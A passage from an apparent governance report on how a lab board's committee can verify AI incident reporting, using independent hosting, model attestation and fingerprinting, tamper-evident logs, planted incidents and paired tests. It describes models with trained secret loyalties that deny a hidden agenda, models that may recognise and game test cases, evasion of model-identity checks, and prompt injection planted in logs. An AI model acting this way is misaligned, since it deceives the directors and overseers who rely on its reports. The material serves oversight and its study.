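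The result gives some reason to think that a committee's model would not make a candid chief executive stop telling the board about problems, but it is much less informative about a deceptive one. In Ferreira and Li's theory, the board receives either a true account of a problem or nothing, and the chief executive cannot send a false report or alter the board's AI. The theory therefore cannot show how likely tampering is or how much an independent model would help against it. It also assumes that the board gives better advice than AI working alone. That assumption might fail first at an AI lab, where the chief executive has early access to the strongest models. In the theory, a chief executive who didn't need the directors' advice would have no reason to tell them about a problem.

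The two views partly concern different information. Larcker and colleagues mainly discuss facts already recorded in documents and databases, which an independent model can read whether or not the chief executive shares them. Ferreira and Li describe what a chief executive knows but has not told anyone, such as a doubt about a deal. Incident reports are mostly the first kind of information, particularly if the charter requires them. A committee can address both arguments by letting its model read operational records but not notes of conversations in which the chief executive sought directors' advice.

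## Running the board's analysis outside the company

Even if a committee chooses its own model, whoever administers the machines it runs on can read the directors' questions, edit the system prompt, swap the model for another and choose which records it receives. If the lab's engineers administer those machines, leadership gets back most of the control that the committee meant to take away. An independently hosted analysis tool keeps the model, its prompt and its copies of company records on machines that leadership cannot administer.

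### Who could host it

| Host | Main strength | Who could lean on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit firm | Long practice in testing company data and keeping it confidential | The company, if it buys other services from the firm | May know little about AI agents' records |
| Technical evaluator | Can tell a real incident from a harmless one | The lab, which controls access to its future models | Small staff, perhaps with weaker security |
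| Trustee | Clear legal duty to the committee | Few people, if it has no other business with the lab | Has to hire engineers and cannot easily judge their work |
| Sealed environment inside the lab | Records never leave the building | Lab staff who control the power, the network and the door | The committee needs experts to confirm that the seal works |

An audit firm should not host the tool for a lab whose accounts it audits, because American rules restrict the other services an auditor may sell to a client, and a dispute over incident counts could affect the audit. A trustee here means a law firm or trust company that holds the machines and passwords for the committee, not one of the trustees who elect Anthropic's directors. A sealed environment is a group of machines in the lab's own data centre that run only software the committee has approved and that the lab's administrators cannot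 log in to.

A technical evaluator under contract to the committee is probably the best host for ordinary records, because judging incidents is the hardest part of the work.

### An honest tool with a filtered feed

In the hypothetical quarter used earlier, 400 of the lab's 200,000 agent sessions contained a real incident. If someone removed those 400 before sending the rest to the host, the committee's model would correctly report that it had found no incidents in the 199,600 sessions it received. A better model or a more secure host would not prevent this.

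Financial auditors have the same problem, because much of their evidence comes from the client's own software. *AS 1105* is the audit evidence standard of the PCAOB, the US regulator of public company auditors. It requires auditors who use information produced by the company to test its accuracy and completeness, or the company's controls over them. Asking employees is not enough by itself. Auditors cannot project results from a hand-picked set of items to the whole population, or make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind. By that reasoning, a second summary drawn from the same feed would add little to the first.

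The standard applies to audits of financial statements and the controls behind them, so it does not require anyone to test a count of AI incidents. Auditors also do not always follow it. PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) lists the testing of company data as a common area of deficiency in its 2021 and 2022 inspections. The committee should therefore write the duty to test the company's data into the host's contract and ask to see the tests.

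Copying records at the source removes the easiest opportunity for filtering. The software that records a session can send copies to the company's storage and the host at the same time, before an analyst decides which sessions to exclude as tests or duplicates. The host may still exclude those sessions, but it would follow the committee's rules and could report how many it excluded.

If the records are too sensitive to leave the lab, the software can instead send a fingerprint of each one, a short code that a standard formula computes from the file. Any change to the file produces a different code. Fingerprints for 200,000 sessions, at 32 bytes each, take up 6.4 megabytes and reveal practically nothing about the contents. When the host later asks for a session, it can check that the record still matches its fingerprint. The company could lose or withhold a record, but the host would know that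 it had existed.

The committee and management should also agree on a list of feeds before the quarter begins, showing each platform, the kinds of record it produces and the expected volume. If they waited until after a bad quarter, somebody could easily find a plausible reason to leave a platform out. The contractor's system that produced no records in the inventory would be listed as a known gap, and management would have to add any new platform before agents started running on it.

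Comparing the feed with an independent total shows whether everything on the list arrived. The total should come from a system that the data team does not run, such as the login service or the computing bill. The comparison needs to be exact. The 400 missing sessions would be 0.2 per cent of the total, so an analyst who tolerated differences of up to 1 per cent would ignore a gap that contained every incident of the quarter. Checking 200 sessions picked at random from the independent list would have only a 33 per cent chance of finding a missing one. A better method is for the login service to number every session as it starts, so that the host can compare the two lists in full by computer in seconds.

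If the lab rents computers from a cloud provider, the host should ask the provider directly for the usage figures. PCAOB treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence that auditors obtain directly as more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. When a company passes on electronic information it received from outside, such as a cloud invoice, a new paragraph of the standard requires auditors to find out how the company handled the information and to test either whether anybody modified it or the controls over its handling. The rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025).

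The lab's engineers write the recording software, and none of these steps would reveal whether it fails to log a certain kind of action. An assessor should read the code, then start a few sessions and check what reaches the host. According to the auditing standard, watching a procedure gives evidence only about that moment, and people may behave differently when observed, so the assessor should choose the day and give no notice.

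### Checking which model is answering

If the host runs an open-weight model, the committee's technical adviser can compute the fingerprint of the model file and compare it with the one recorded at approval. This confirms which file is on the disk, but the host could still send the committee's requests to a different model or add instructions to the prompt.

Attestation covers more. Some processors can set aside a trusted execution environment, a region of memory that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how the processor measures the code and data loaded there and signs a report with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The adviser compares the report with a list of approved measurements. The result is only as good as the hardware, the manufacturer's security and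 the list, so the adviser should keep the list and update it whenever the committee approves new software. Attestation also proves nothing about the feed, so a machine given only the 199,600 harmless sessions could still produce a valid report.

The protection takes little extra computing, at least for small models. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran an 8-billion-parameter model on a single chip and found that the sealed mode cut its output rate by about 3 per cent when it served 64 requests at once and by 15 per cent when it served one. Cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a text would not require trust in the hardware, but it is far too slow. Figures collected by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) in *DiFR* imply that proving a 2,000-token report from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 41 days of computing.

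Where attestation is unavailable, the committee can compare a model's outputs with those of a trusted copy. Gao and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that did not statistically match those of Meta's published weights. Cai and colleagues have since shown how to evade the method. When they replaced 20 per cent of a model's answers with answers from a compressed version, the test did no better than chance. They also describe a provider that recognises test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. Either technique would suit someone who wanted to slant only a few board papers.

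Newer methods are cheaper and more sensitive. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models, in four languages, for things such as a random number, colour or city. Each model favours certain answers, so the spread of its answers to a repeated question can help identify it. The method can expose a host that runs a different model under the approved name. It is less suited to detecting slight retraining of the approved model, because Bruckner set the error rate by comparing different models. It also raises false alarms when an honest host uses different software. In 10 of 34 cases where two providers served the same model, their answers differed as much as those of some unrelated models.

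*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect small changes to a model over time. The researchers repeatedly send the model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it gives to its most likely next words. The averages shift if anyone alters the model, and the researchers could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation, were much harder to detect. The method requires a service to return the probabilities, and only 23 per cent of those the researchers could reach on one large marketplace did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids that requirement by finding questions on which a model is almost evenly split between two next words, where a tiny change to the model can make it favour one of them.

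Karvonen and colleagues replay a sample of the model's outputs. The host records the random numbers the model used to choose its words, and a checker runs the same prompt and random numbers through a trusted copy and compares the words. In their tests, more than 98 per cent of the tokens matched when the provider was honest. This may be the most useful check for a board, because the adviser can pick the sample after the committee has received the answers, so the host cannot treat test questions differently. It should also reveal a secret addition to the prompt. The researchers tested the method on compression and software faults, not on a slanted model, but it should also detect a slant, because a slant can mislead directors only by changing the words.

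| Method | Accuracy in the researchers' tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' comparison, as rerun by Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect | $146 a year for hourly checks |
| Probabilities of the next word | 0.915 on the same scale | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| Evenly split questions | Similar to the probability method | About a thirtieth of the next cheapest method that reads only text |
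| One-word questions | Wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts 7.3% of impostors | $0.21 per model |
| Replay on a trusted copy | Above 0.999 for a heavily compressed model, from 300 tokens | One extra reading of each sampled text |

Most of these results come from much smaller models than a committee would use. If each one-word check has a 7.3 per cent chance of a false alarm, four quarterly checks have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one. The committee should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to look at the host's records, not as proof of tampering.

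If the committee uses a commercial provider, it has no copy of the weights for a replay and may have to rely on watching for changes unless the provider cooperates. In one cooperative scheme, described in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an auditor registers the approved models in advance and trains each to favour a secret set of words in the short account of its reasoning that accompanies an answer. The auditor can later check those accounts without access to the provider's systems. But the check does not establish which model wrote the answer itself, and directors mainly rely on the answer.

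### Secrets, privilege, attacks and rehiring

Management's most serious objection will be that agent records contain trade secrets and dangerous material, such as unreleased code, training methods and, in cyber tests, working attacks. But the host does not need the lab's weights, and most questions about incidents concern what an agent tried to do and who knew about it. Software can remove code from the records, provided the host knows how many passages were removed and can ask to see them. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider how any restriction on a third party's evidence affects its reliability, and the host's report should likewise list what the host did not see. Some sessions will make no sense without the dangerous material, and those should stay inside the lab.

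Lawyers will raise attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential requests for legal advice out of court. Goodwin explains that a company generally loses the privilege if it shows the material to any third party, but loses protection for work prepared for litigation only if it discloses that work to an adversary. Two federal courts reached different results in February 2026. In *United States v. Heppner*, a New York court refused to protect documents that a defendant had made with a public AI tool on his own initiative. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan court protected a self-represented woman's AI queries as work prepared for litigation.

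The risk is much smaller for incident records, because a log of what an agent did is not a request for legal advice and a court could probably order the company to produce it anyway. The feed should leave out correspondence with lawyers. The committee's own lawyers should decide what counts as legal advice, since a general counsel who reports to the chief executive could use that label to keep records out of the feed. The committee's lawyers should also hire the host and direct any analysis of the company's legal exposure, which should be done in a separate workspace. Goodwin recommends that counsel direct such work and document that they did so.

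A Delaware ruling this year quoted a chief executive's conversations with a chatbot about how to avoid a payment of up to $250 million, and noted that some of the logs had been deleted, according to an article on Mondaq. Allowing chatbot logs as evidence would also help anyone who had to prove that a chief executive had tampered with a report, though directors may dislike the thought of their own questions appearing in a judgment.

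A host that held a leading lab's internal records would attract hackers and foreign governments. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that companies hosting AI models and data are targets. The host could reduce the risk by holding less data. It could keep fingerprints of every session but the contents of only the few thousand it is reading, on machines without an internet connection. It could delete those contents once the committee has accepted the quarter's report, unless a lawsuit is likely. An outside security firm should try to break in before the first real records arrive. Even so, a second copy of the records gives attackers another place to steal them from, and a small evaluator may never match the lab's own security.

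A host that wants another contract may also be lenient with the people who can renew it. Under the auditing standard, auditors ask whether a company could influence a specialist through employment, money or other ties. The committee should sign the host's contract and pay for it from its own budget. A single fixed term of perhaps four years, with full payment if the committee ends it early, would remove much of the incentive to please. There may be too few capable evaluators to ban reappointment permanently, so a gap of some years before a second term is more realistic. Once a year, another firm should analyse the same quarter's records without seeing the host's result. The host might still try to please the committee, which may itself prefer a quarter without bad findings, and a second firm would only partly solve that because the same directors would hire it.

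### When to keep the analysis inside the lab

An outside host that reads a small sample will miss many incidents. In the earlier example, after the lab raised its monitoring threshold, the 199,520 sessions that the monitor did not flag included 220 real incidents. A random sample of 400 of those sessions has about a 36 per cent chance of containing at least one. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 11, enough for a rough estimate of the total, and would cost $5,000 at the earlier made-up price of 50 cents a session. But the lab would then be exporting 10,000 sessions every quarter, which would make management's worries about secrets and theft harder to dismiss.

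A sealed environment is the better choice when the committee wants its model to read everything, or when the records describe working cyberattacks, biological hazards or the lab's training methods. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a version for safety tests. The lab and the auditor each load their confidential material into a trusted execution environment, the tests run there, and the hardware signs the results for publication in a register. A board's version would hold the lab's records and the committee's model, and release only the analysis.

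Only the committee's adviser should have logins, and the signed reports should go straight to the adviser. An outside trustee should keep the session fingerprints so that the lab cannot secretly remove records on their way to the sealed machines. Physical access to a computer allows more kinds of attack than network access, so the machines should preferably be in a data centre that another company runs. The lab could still cut the power, but the adviser would notice the missing reports at once.

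If the lab cannot provide suitable hardware, or the committee cannot find an adviser able to check it, the committee has only the word of the lab's own administrators that the seal holds. An outside host with a smaller feed would then be safer.

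## Keeping records of model use that leadership cannot rewrite

An outside host or a sealed environment protects the committee's own analysis, but management will still write most of the board pack with models that leadership controls. The charter's right to inspect prompts, thresholds and rejected drafts is of little use if nobody kept them. The committee therefore needs a log of how staff used those models, and leadership must not be able to alter it.

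### Management override

Auditors already plan for the possibility of management override, in which the people who run a company's controls bypass them. PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the American standard on fraud in financial audits, explains that managers are unusually well placed to commit fraud because they can manipulate the accounting records, or direct employees to do it, while the controls appear to work normally. Morrow's *Achilles' heel* describes an audit committee chair who learns that the company may have overstated the previous year's revenue. The chair is stunned, because management and the auditors had both signed off the controls as effective.

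The subtitle of *Management override of internal controls* (2005), a pamphlet from the American accountancy body AICPA, calls override the "Achilles' heel of fraud prevention". According to Compliance Week's *What management might expect from audit committees*, the pamphlet gives audit committees six measures against fraud hidden behind seemingly legitimate management decisions. Raising a monitoring threshold to cut false alarms could be such a decision.

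Auditors have to test for management override of controls even when they believe the managers are honest. If a board committee adopts the same rule for reports written by models, it can present its checks as routine, so nobody needs to take them as an accusation.

The doctrine is an imperfect model for these records. *AS 2401* covers financial statements, not counts of AI incidents. It says that people may forge signatures or falsify electronic approvals, but also that auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained to do so. An auditor who received an ordinary log file from management would probably accept it as genuine. The log therefore has to reveal tampering without relying on anyone to recognize a forgery.

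### What to record

The most relevant current guidance is *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) from COSO, a body sponsored by five American accounting and audit associations. American companies usually start from COSO's framework when designing internal controls. For AI uses with a significant impact, the 2026 guidance recommends keeping enough information to support an investigation, such as prompts, outputs, system messages, the model version, its parameters and any plug-ins. It also advises companies to treat prompts and thresholds as controlled settings, with a version history and documented approvals.

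| Item | What the log should hold |
|---|---|
| Model | Version, settings, plug-ins and the fingerprint of the model file |
| System prompt | The full text, with the old and new wording of every change |
| Inputs | The saved query and a fingerprint of the records it returned |
| Drafts | Every draft, including rejected ones, and the random numbers the model used |
| Thresholds and grading instructions | Old and new versions, the reason for the change and the date it expires |
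| Human edits | The text before and after, and the editor's name |
| Approvals | Who approved each change, and when |

The random numbers let the committee's adviser run the replay check described earlier. The expiry date adapts a COSO suggestion for rules that suppress alerts. If the head of monitoring raises a threshold because of a temporary flood of false alarms, the old value returns after, say, 90 days unless somebody justifies the change again.

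Software should write the log entries as events happen, because staff who fill in a log at the end of the quarter will forget some events and tidy up others. People need to supply only the reasons and approvals. COSO recommends separating the people who can change an AI system's settings from those who approve the changes. This helps against a careless engineer, but much less against a chief executive they both report to. The PCAOB warns that employees who collude can give auditors false evidence that a control worked. At least one approver of a threshold change should therefore report to someone outside the chief executive's reporting line, such as the head of internal audit.

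COSO does not discuss senior managers bypassing these controls, or logs that an outsider can check for alterations. Its guidance is voluntary, and Deloitte's summary, *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (IAS Plus, 2026), advises against treating it as a prescriptive rulebook. A committee could adopt COSO's list of what the log should contain almost unchanged, but it would have to look elsewhere for the log's design.

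### How the log reveals a change

In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. The example below continues the story of the stricter threshold. Its fingerprints are made up and have four characters, while real ones usually have 64.

| Entry | Event | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 August: the monitoring team installs version 7 of its model | None | a41f |
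| 2 | 11 August: the head of monitoring proposes a stricter threshold | a41f | 09d2 |
| 3 | 12 August: the head of monitoring applies it; second approver: none | 09d2 | e77b |
| 4 | 5 October: the report-writing model produces four drafts | e77b | 5c10 |
| 5 | 7 October: the chief of staff cuts the paragraph about the threshold | 5c10 | b38e |

Suppose that, after directors start asking questions, someone changes entry 3 to show that the head of safety approved the threshold. This changes the entry's fingerprint, perhaps to 2f96, but entry 4 still contains the old one, e77b. Anyone who recalculates the fingerprints will find the mismatch.

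The forger could put 2f96 into entry 4, but that changes entry 4's fingerprint, so entry 5 no longer matches. Someone who controls the whole log can fix this by rebuilding every later entry, which takes a second or two. The false log would then be consistent, so a chain of fingerprints kept entirely inside the company gives little protection against leadership.

The remedy is to send the latest fingerprint every day to an outside party, who could be the trustee who holds the session fingerprints. The rebuilt log would then end in something other than b38e, the fingerprint the trustee received on the night of 7 October. Earlier deposits would show roughly where the forgery begins, since the log's fingerprints would match the trustee's up to 11 August and differ from 12 August onwards. The trustee learns nothing about the log's contents and only has to keep each fingerprint with the time it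 arrived.

Someone can rewrite the records undetected only until the next deposit. If the company makes a deposit every midnight, a forger could add the false approval undetected at five in the afternoon on 12 August, but by the next morning it would be too late. If the company made deposits only at the end of each quarter, the forger would have seven weeks, until 30 September.

Frequent deposits take little storage, about 280 kilobytes for a year of hourly ones. Daily deposits may be enough for most of the quarter, but the company should switch to hourly ones in the weeks when staff assemble the board pack, because most of the drafting and cutting happens then. The trustee should tell the committee's adviser as soon as a deposit fails to arrive.

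All of this protects an entry only from later changes. If the head of monitoring gives a false reason for the new threshold on 12 August, the log will preserve the false reason.

### A precedent from web security

Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind. A website proves its identity with a certificate issued by a company called a certificate authority. If the authority issues a certificate to the wrong person, an impostor can pose as the site. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) proposed recording every certificate in public logs that operators can only add entries to. The design assumes that the log operators may be dishonest. Google's Chrome browser has required new certificates to appear in such logs since 2018.

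These logs use a tree of fingerprints instead of a simple chain. With four entries, the software takes the fingerprint of each one, combines the first two fingerprints into one and the last two into another, and then combines those two into a final fingerprint. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the fingerprint of entry 4 and the joint fingerprint of entries 1 and 2. A checker who has entry 3 can compute the rest and compare the final fingerprint with the published one. For a log of 200,000 entries, the proof needs at most 18 fingerprints, or 576 bytes. The operator can use a similar proof to show that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

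A board could use the same method to limit what it has to disclose. Management could prove to an assessor that one rejected draft was in the log on a given date without handing over any other draft.

An operator might show different versions of its log to different people. Laurie and colleagues explain that outsiders can catch this by comparing the final fingerprints they each received. The committee's adviser should likewise get the log from the company and the fingerprint directly from the trustee.

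The design also lets browsers reject any certificate that lacks proof of submission to a log, which gives authorities a strong reason to log everything. A committee can similarly return any board paper that lacks its log entry number. The people named in a false certificate are the most likely to notice it. If the system had automatically notified approvers of every approval recorded under their names, the head of safety would have learned of the false one within minutes, but would still have had to be willing to tell the committee.

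The precedent also shows how easily people can disagree about what a deadline requires. When a log accepts a certificate, its operator promises to add it within a fixed time, the Maximum Merge Delay. In the online discussion *Maximum Merge Delay*, one participant complained that the standard's statements about what must happen by then "aren't entirely consistent" and asked whether the operator must also have published the result. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, 2021) later revised the standard. A committee should define its own interval as the time between an event and the trustee's confirmation that it has received a fingerprint covering that event.

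Certificate logs are public, and thousands of website owners have a reason to check them for certificates in their names. A lab's log would be confidential, with perhaps one adviser reading it, so detection would depend much more on that person doing the job.

### Runs that never reach the log

Someone who wanted to slant a report would probably avoid creating an entry at all. An analyst could run the report-writing model from another account, or a manager could ask a colleague to remove a number from a slide. Fingerprints cannot reveal either act if there is no entry to check.

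Financial auditors face this problem with journal entries, the individual records that make up a company's accounts. *AS 2401* directs them to test adjustments made directly in a draft of the financial statements without a formal entry. Bramwell reports in *PCAOB Puts Spotlight on Journal Entries in Latest ‘Audit Focus’* that the regulator's staff also remind auditors to test whether the set of entries they received is complete. The staff still find many deficiencies in this part of audits, which suggests it is easy to neglect.

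The best test of the log is a second count from a different source. If the log lists 14 drafting runs for a quarter's board pack, but the computing records, which the company keeps to schedule and bill for machines, show 19, the committee's adviser should ask for an explanation of each of the other five.

Three of the five might be automatic retries after a crash, in which case the scheduling system should show a crash just before each one. The fourth might be an engineer's test that left an output file. If nobody can account for the fifth, it may be a draft that somebody didn't like. PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* advises auditors to corroborate management's explanations of important matters, for example with documents from independent sources. The adviser should not accept "they were probably tests" for all five. Even a few unlogged runs matter, because each extra draft is another chance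 to get one that plays down an incident.

An unexplained run does not prove misconduct. *AS 2401* notes that companies also lose or misfile documents innocently. A gap in the records that recurs every quarter, or appears only in quarters with bad news, would be more troubling.

As with the session totals, the two counts must come from systems that different people run. This is harder at an AI lab than at most companies, because the lab may own the machines and keep the computing records itself. Sending the totals to the trustee along with the daily fingerprint would at least prevent anyone from adjusting them later.

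Neither count would include a draft that an employee wrote with a consumer chatbot on a personal phone. COSO recommends periodic scans or surveys to find such unauthorised use, which it calls shadow AI, but a survey will not find someone who is hiding it. It may work better to compare the final paper with the logs. The paper should equal one of the logged drafts plus the logged edits, and ordinary software can test this word by word. If a sentence came from neither, a reviewer can ask the editor where it came from. The test also finds text that somebody pasted into a new file to escape the version history.

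No logging system will capture all of a chief executive's influence. If a chief executive tells the head of monitoring over lunch that the incident numbers are too high, the log will show only that the incident threshold changed the next day, with a plausible reason given.

### More entries than anyone can read

A log that records everything soon becomes too long to read. If a quarter produced 3,000 entries and each took five minutes, reading them all would take 250 hours. Auditors search large sets of journal entries for features that fraudulent ones often share, and several of these features are also useful for checking a log of model use.

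| Warning sign in journal entries | Equivalent in the log |
|---|---|
| Made by someone who does not usually make them | A prompt edit by a person outside the reporting team |
| Recorded at the end of the period with little explanation | A change without a reason in the week before the board pack goes out |
| Posted to a seldom-used account | A run on a platform that the reporting team rarely uses |
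| Outside the normal course of business | An emergency change that skipped the usual approval |

If these signs picked out 60 of the 3,000 entries, the adviser could read those 60 in five hours. A simple filter can find them by date, name and type of change, so no model has to read the log.

A dishonest manager could learn the signs and avoid them, for instance by making the change early in the quarter and giving a good reason for it. The PCAOB warns that override can happen in unpredictable ways and that fraudulent entries can appear at any time of year. The adviser should therefore also review some entries picked at random, and vary the filters without telling management. Having people read a sample of the underlying agent sessions is a separate check.

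A filter is not enough to read the drafts, and the company may offer to have one of its own models compare them. COSO favours using AI models to check one another but specifies independent models, so the committee should use its own model for the comparison.

The log could also mislead the committee's model. It contains text from other models and from staff, and a rejected draft might include an instruction for any AI reader to report no problems. COSO lists such prompt injection among the main risks of generative AI. The adviser can test for it by planting a harmless instruction in a copy of the log and seeing whether the committee's model follows it.

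### What the law requires

Stanford Law School describes no law that requires an AI lab to keep the prompts and drafts behind its board reports. The closest is probably California's SB 53, which covers developers of models trained with more than about 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades internal oversight, and periodically send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

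As described, these duties require reporting, which a lab could do without a tamper-evident log. But the same staff and models may well write both the summaries for the state and the board's papers, so a slant in one could easily appear in the other, and the log should cover both.

The EU's AI Act requires logging in systems that it classes as high-risk, such as hiring tools. A tool that drafts board papers would probably fall outside that class. In the United States, section 1519 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to falsify a record with intent to obstruct a federal investigation. That law might not apply to an executive who rewrote a log only to mislead directors.

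Delaware's duty of oversight gives directors a reason to ask for logs of model use. Stanford Law School argues that a company invites liability if it designs its systems so that nobody can reconstruct the history of its code and models for a board or a regulator. The case against directors is strongest if somebody specifically warned them that a design would make the system impossible to monitor and they went ahead without adequate controls. No court has yet decided such a case about AI, and the frameworks that recommend permanent logs are voluntary. Still, a committee will be in a better position if it asks management in writing whether the company keeps such logs and records the answer in the minutes.

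### Storage, privacy and guarded use

Storage is the smallest burden of keeping these records. A session of 50,000 tokens is about 200 kilobytes of text. At that size, 19 drafting runs would fill about 4 megabytes, and all 200,000 agent sessions in the hypothetical quarter would fill about 40 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Keeping a copy of every version of the report-writing model would take much more space and give thieves another target. The lab could keep those copies in its own secure storage while the trustee holds their fingerprints.

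Skilled staff will cost more. Stanford Law School cites a report by NIST, the American standards agency, which found that companies' logs are often scattered across many systems and that experts who can oversee AI are hard to find. A lab that tried to log every use of every model might never finish the project. COSO recommends documentation in proportion to a use's importance, so the committee could start with the five or six numbers that would most embarrass leadership, then extend the log.

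Privacy is a more serious objection, since the log will show who wrote, cut and approved each sentence. It could expose an employee who tried to restore a paragraph about incidents that the chief of staff had removed from a paper. The company should therefore limit leadership's ability to read the log as well as its ability to change it. Managers need to see changes to the systems they run, but only the committee's adviser should be able to search the whole log by name. The company should also promise not to use the log to assess anyone's performance.

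If the log holds only a fingerprint of each draft and the company stores the text separately, it can delete old text on a fixed schedule without breaking the chain. The log should record each deletion, along with the committee's approval. It would still prove that a deleted draft had existed, though nobody could read it. This schedule partly follows Goodwin's advice that boards should regularly delete AI-generated material, but the committee should suspend it when a lawsuit or an inquiry is likely.

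People will also behave differently if they know every draft is on record. Some will write more carefully, which is partly the purpose. Others will try out awkward wording on a personal account, which will make the log less complete than it was before anybody worried about it. A lawyer might reasonably advise a team not to ask the model how an incident would look in court.

A compromise is to start logging only when staff give the tool data for a board paper. They could still ask a model general questions or polish an email in private. Text for the paper would have to pass through the logged tool, and the word-by-word comparison would reveal any that did not. Staff would lose some candid exploration, but directors would gain a record of how management arrived at the paper's wording.

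## Testing report-writing models for hidden slant

A committee can learn from a complete log which model wrote each draft and what instructions it had, but not whether somebody trained a preference into the model's weights. To find that kind of slant, the committee has to examine what the model writes. It can commission three tests for this, and its technical adviser or an outside evaluator can run all of them without seeing the weights.

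### Changing only who is affected

In a paired test, the adviser takes a real incident record and makes a copy that differs in one detail. In one version, an agent that deleted a customer's files was running on a product that the chief executive had promoted to investors, and in the other, on a product that the chief executive had tried to close. The report-writing model summarises each version in a separate session. A reader who does not know which version is which then rates how serious each summary makes the incident sound.

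One pair proves little, because a model words its reports differently each time. Suppose the adviser prepares 60 pairs and the reader sees a difference in 20 of them. If the differences were random, each version would be milder in about ten of those 20 pairs. The chance that the version that mattered to the chief executive would be milder in 16 or more of them would be about 6 in 1,000.

An entrant in a July 2026 hackathon tested a small model with a planted loyalty. According to *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, the model denied having any hidden agenda when asked. But when it received business cases that differed only in the company's name, it recommended strict scrutiny for one company and made excuses for the other. One person tested one model over a weekend, so the result shows that the method can work but not how often.

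The adviser also needs to know how the model treats people it has no reason to favour. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would help one politician. When testers knew both the politician and the circumstances that set off the behaviour, the smallest trained model gave loyal-looking answers in 40 per cent of 20 conversations, but the same model without the training gave them in 70 per cent. When the researchers put four other politicians' names into tests of the middle-sized model, it showed the behaviour in 18 per cent of answers for the favoured politician and 4 to 8 per cent for the others. Similarly, a flattering summary of the chief executive's project is weak evidence of slant until the adviser has tested the model with the same facts attributed to other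 executives' projects.

Paired tests depend on guessing whom the model might favour. Forethought recommends testing a prioritised list of possible beneficiaries against matched controls. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 conversations for each combination of beneficiary and triggering circumstance. At that rate, testing a public chatbot for loyalty to any of 1,000 people in any of 100 circumstances would take two million conversations. A board can start with six executives and 12 circumstances, such as a funding round or a bonus date, which would need 1,440 runs.

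A test that only changed executives' names would miss a model that played down every incident equally to protect the whole company. To detect this, the adviser could replace the lab's name with a competitor's, but a competitor's incident would look strange among the lab's own records, and the model might treat the case as a test.

### Planting known incidents

A seeded incident is one that the adviser plants to see whether it reaches the board. For example, the adviser could run a session in which an agent tries to get past a restriction on a dummy system. The session should enter the raw records like any other, so that the test covers the monitoring model, the staff who review its flags and the report-writing model.

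Suppose the adviser plants 40 such sessions among the quarter's 200,000. They are clear cases, so the reporting system normally includes 90 per cent of them, a little better than the 80 per cent of all real incidents that the monitor caught at its old threshold. This quarter, the list of incidents behind the board paper contains 26 of the 40, where the adviser expected about 36. If each case still had a 90 per cent chance of inclusion, independently of the others, the chance of so low a result would be:

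P(26 or fewer) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(40 − k), summed over k from 0 to 26 ≈ 0.00002

C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose which k cases the report includes. The probability is about 2 in 100,000, so bad luck is a very poor explanation.

That calculation treats the 90 per cent as certain. If it came from a single earlier test, in which the report included 36 of 40 cases, the adviser should compare the two samples directly. If the true rate had not changed, the chance of so large a fall would be about 7 in 1,000 (by Fisher's exact test), which is still strong evidence. If the system was already slanted when the adviser measured its normal rate, the 90 per cent would already reflect the slant. The cases also need to vary. Forty copies of one incident would count for little more than a single case, because a monitor that missed one would probably miss them all.

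A test with five cases would be much cheaper but would prove very little:

| | 40 planted cases | 5 planted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Result that prompts an inquiry | 31 or fewer reported | 3 or fewer reported |
| Chance of a false alarm if the true rate is still 90% | 1.5% | 8% |
| Chance of noticing a fall to 65% | 97% | 57% |
| Chance of noticing a fall to 80% | 41% | 26% |

In a test with five cases, a system whose reporting rate had fallen to 65 per cent would still report at least four of them 43 per cent of the time. Even a 40-case test has only a 41 per cent chance of detecting a mild slant, such as a fall to 80 per cent. Repeating it every quarter for a year would raise that chance to 88 per cent, but would also raise the chance of at least one false alarm to 6 per cent.

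The adviser must keep the list of planted cases from leadership. Anyone who had it could ensure that all 40 reached the board while leaving out real incidents, and a system that hides incidents would then get a perfect score. A trustee can hold a cryptographic fingerprint of the list from before the quarter begins, so the adviser can't change the list afterwards without detection.

The models must not be able to recognise the planted cases either, since a model might report faithfully on any that looked like a test. Researchers took similar precautions in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looked for planted flaws in medical prediction models that it could query but not inspect. They made each flawed model reply in exactly the same form as its clean version and checked all 32 models before starting. They also logged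 every query and used a program to flag any that tried to look inside the testing tool. For a board's test, planted sessions should match real ones in length, format, timing and type of account, and the adviser should check the logs for attempts to find them.

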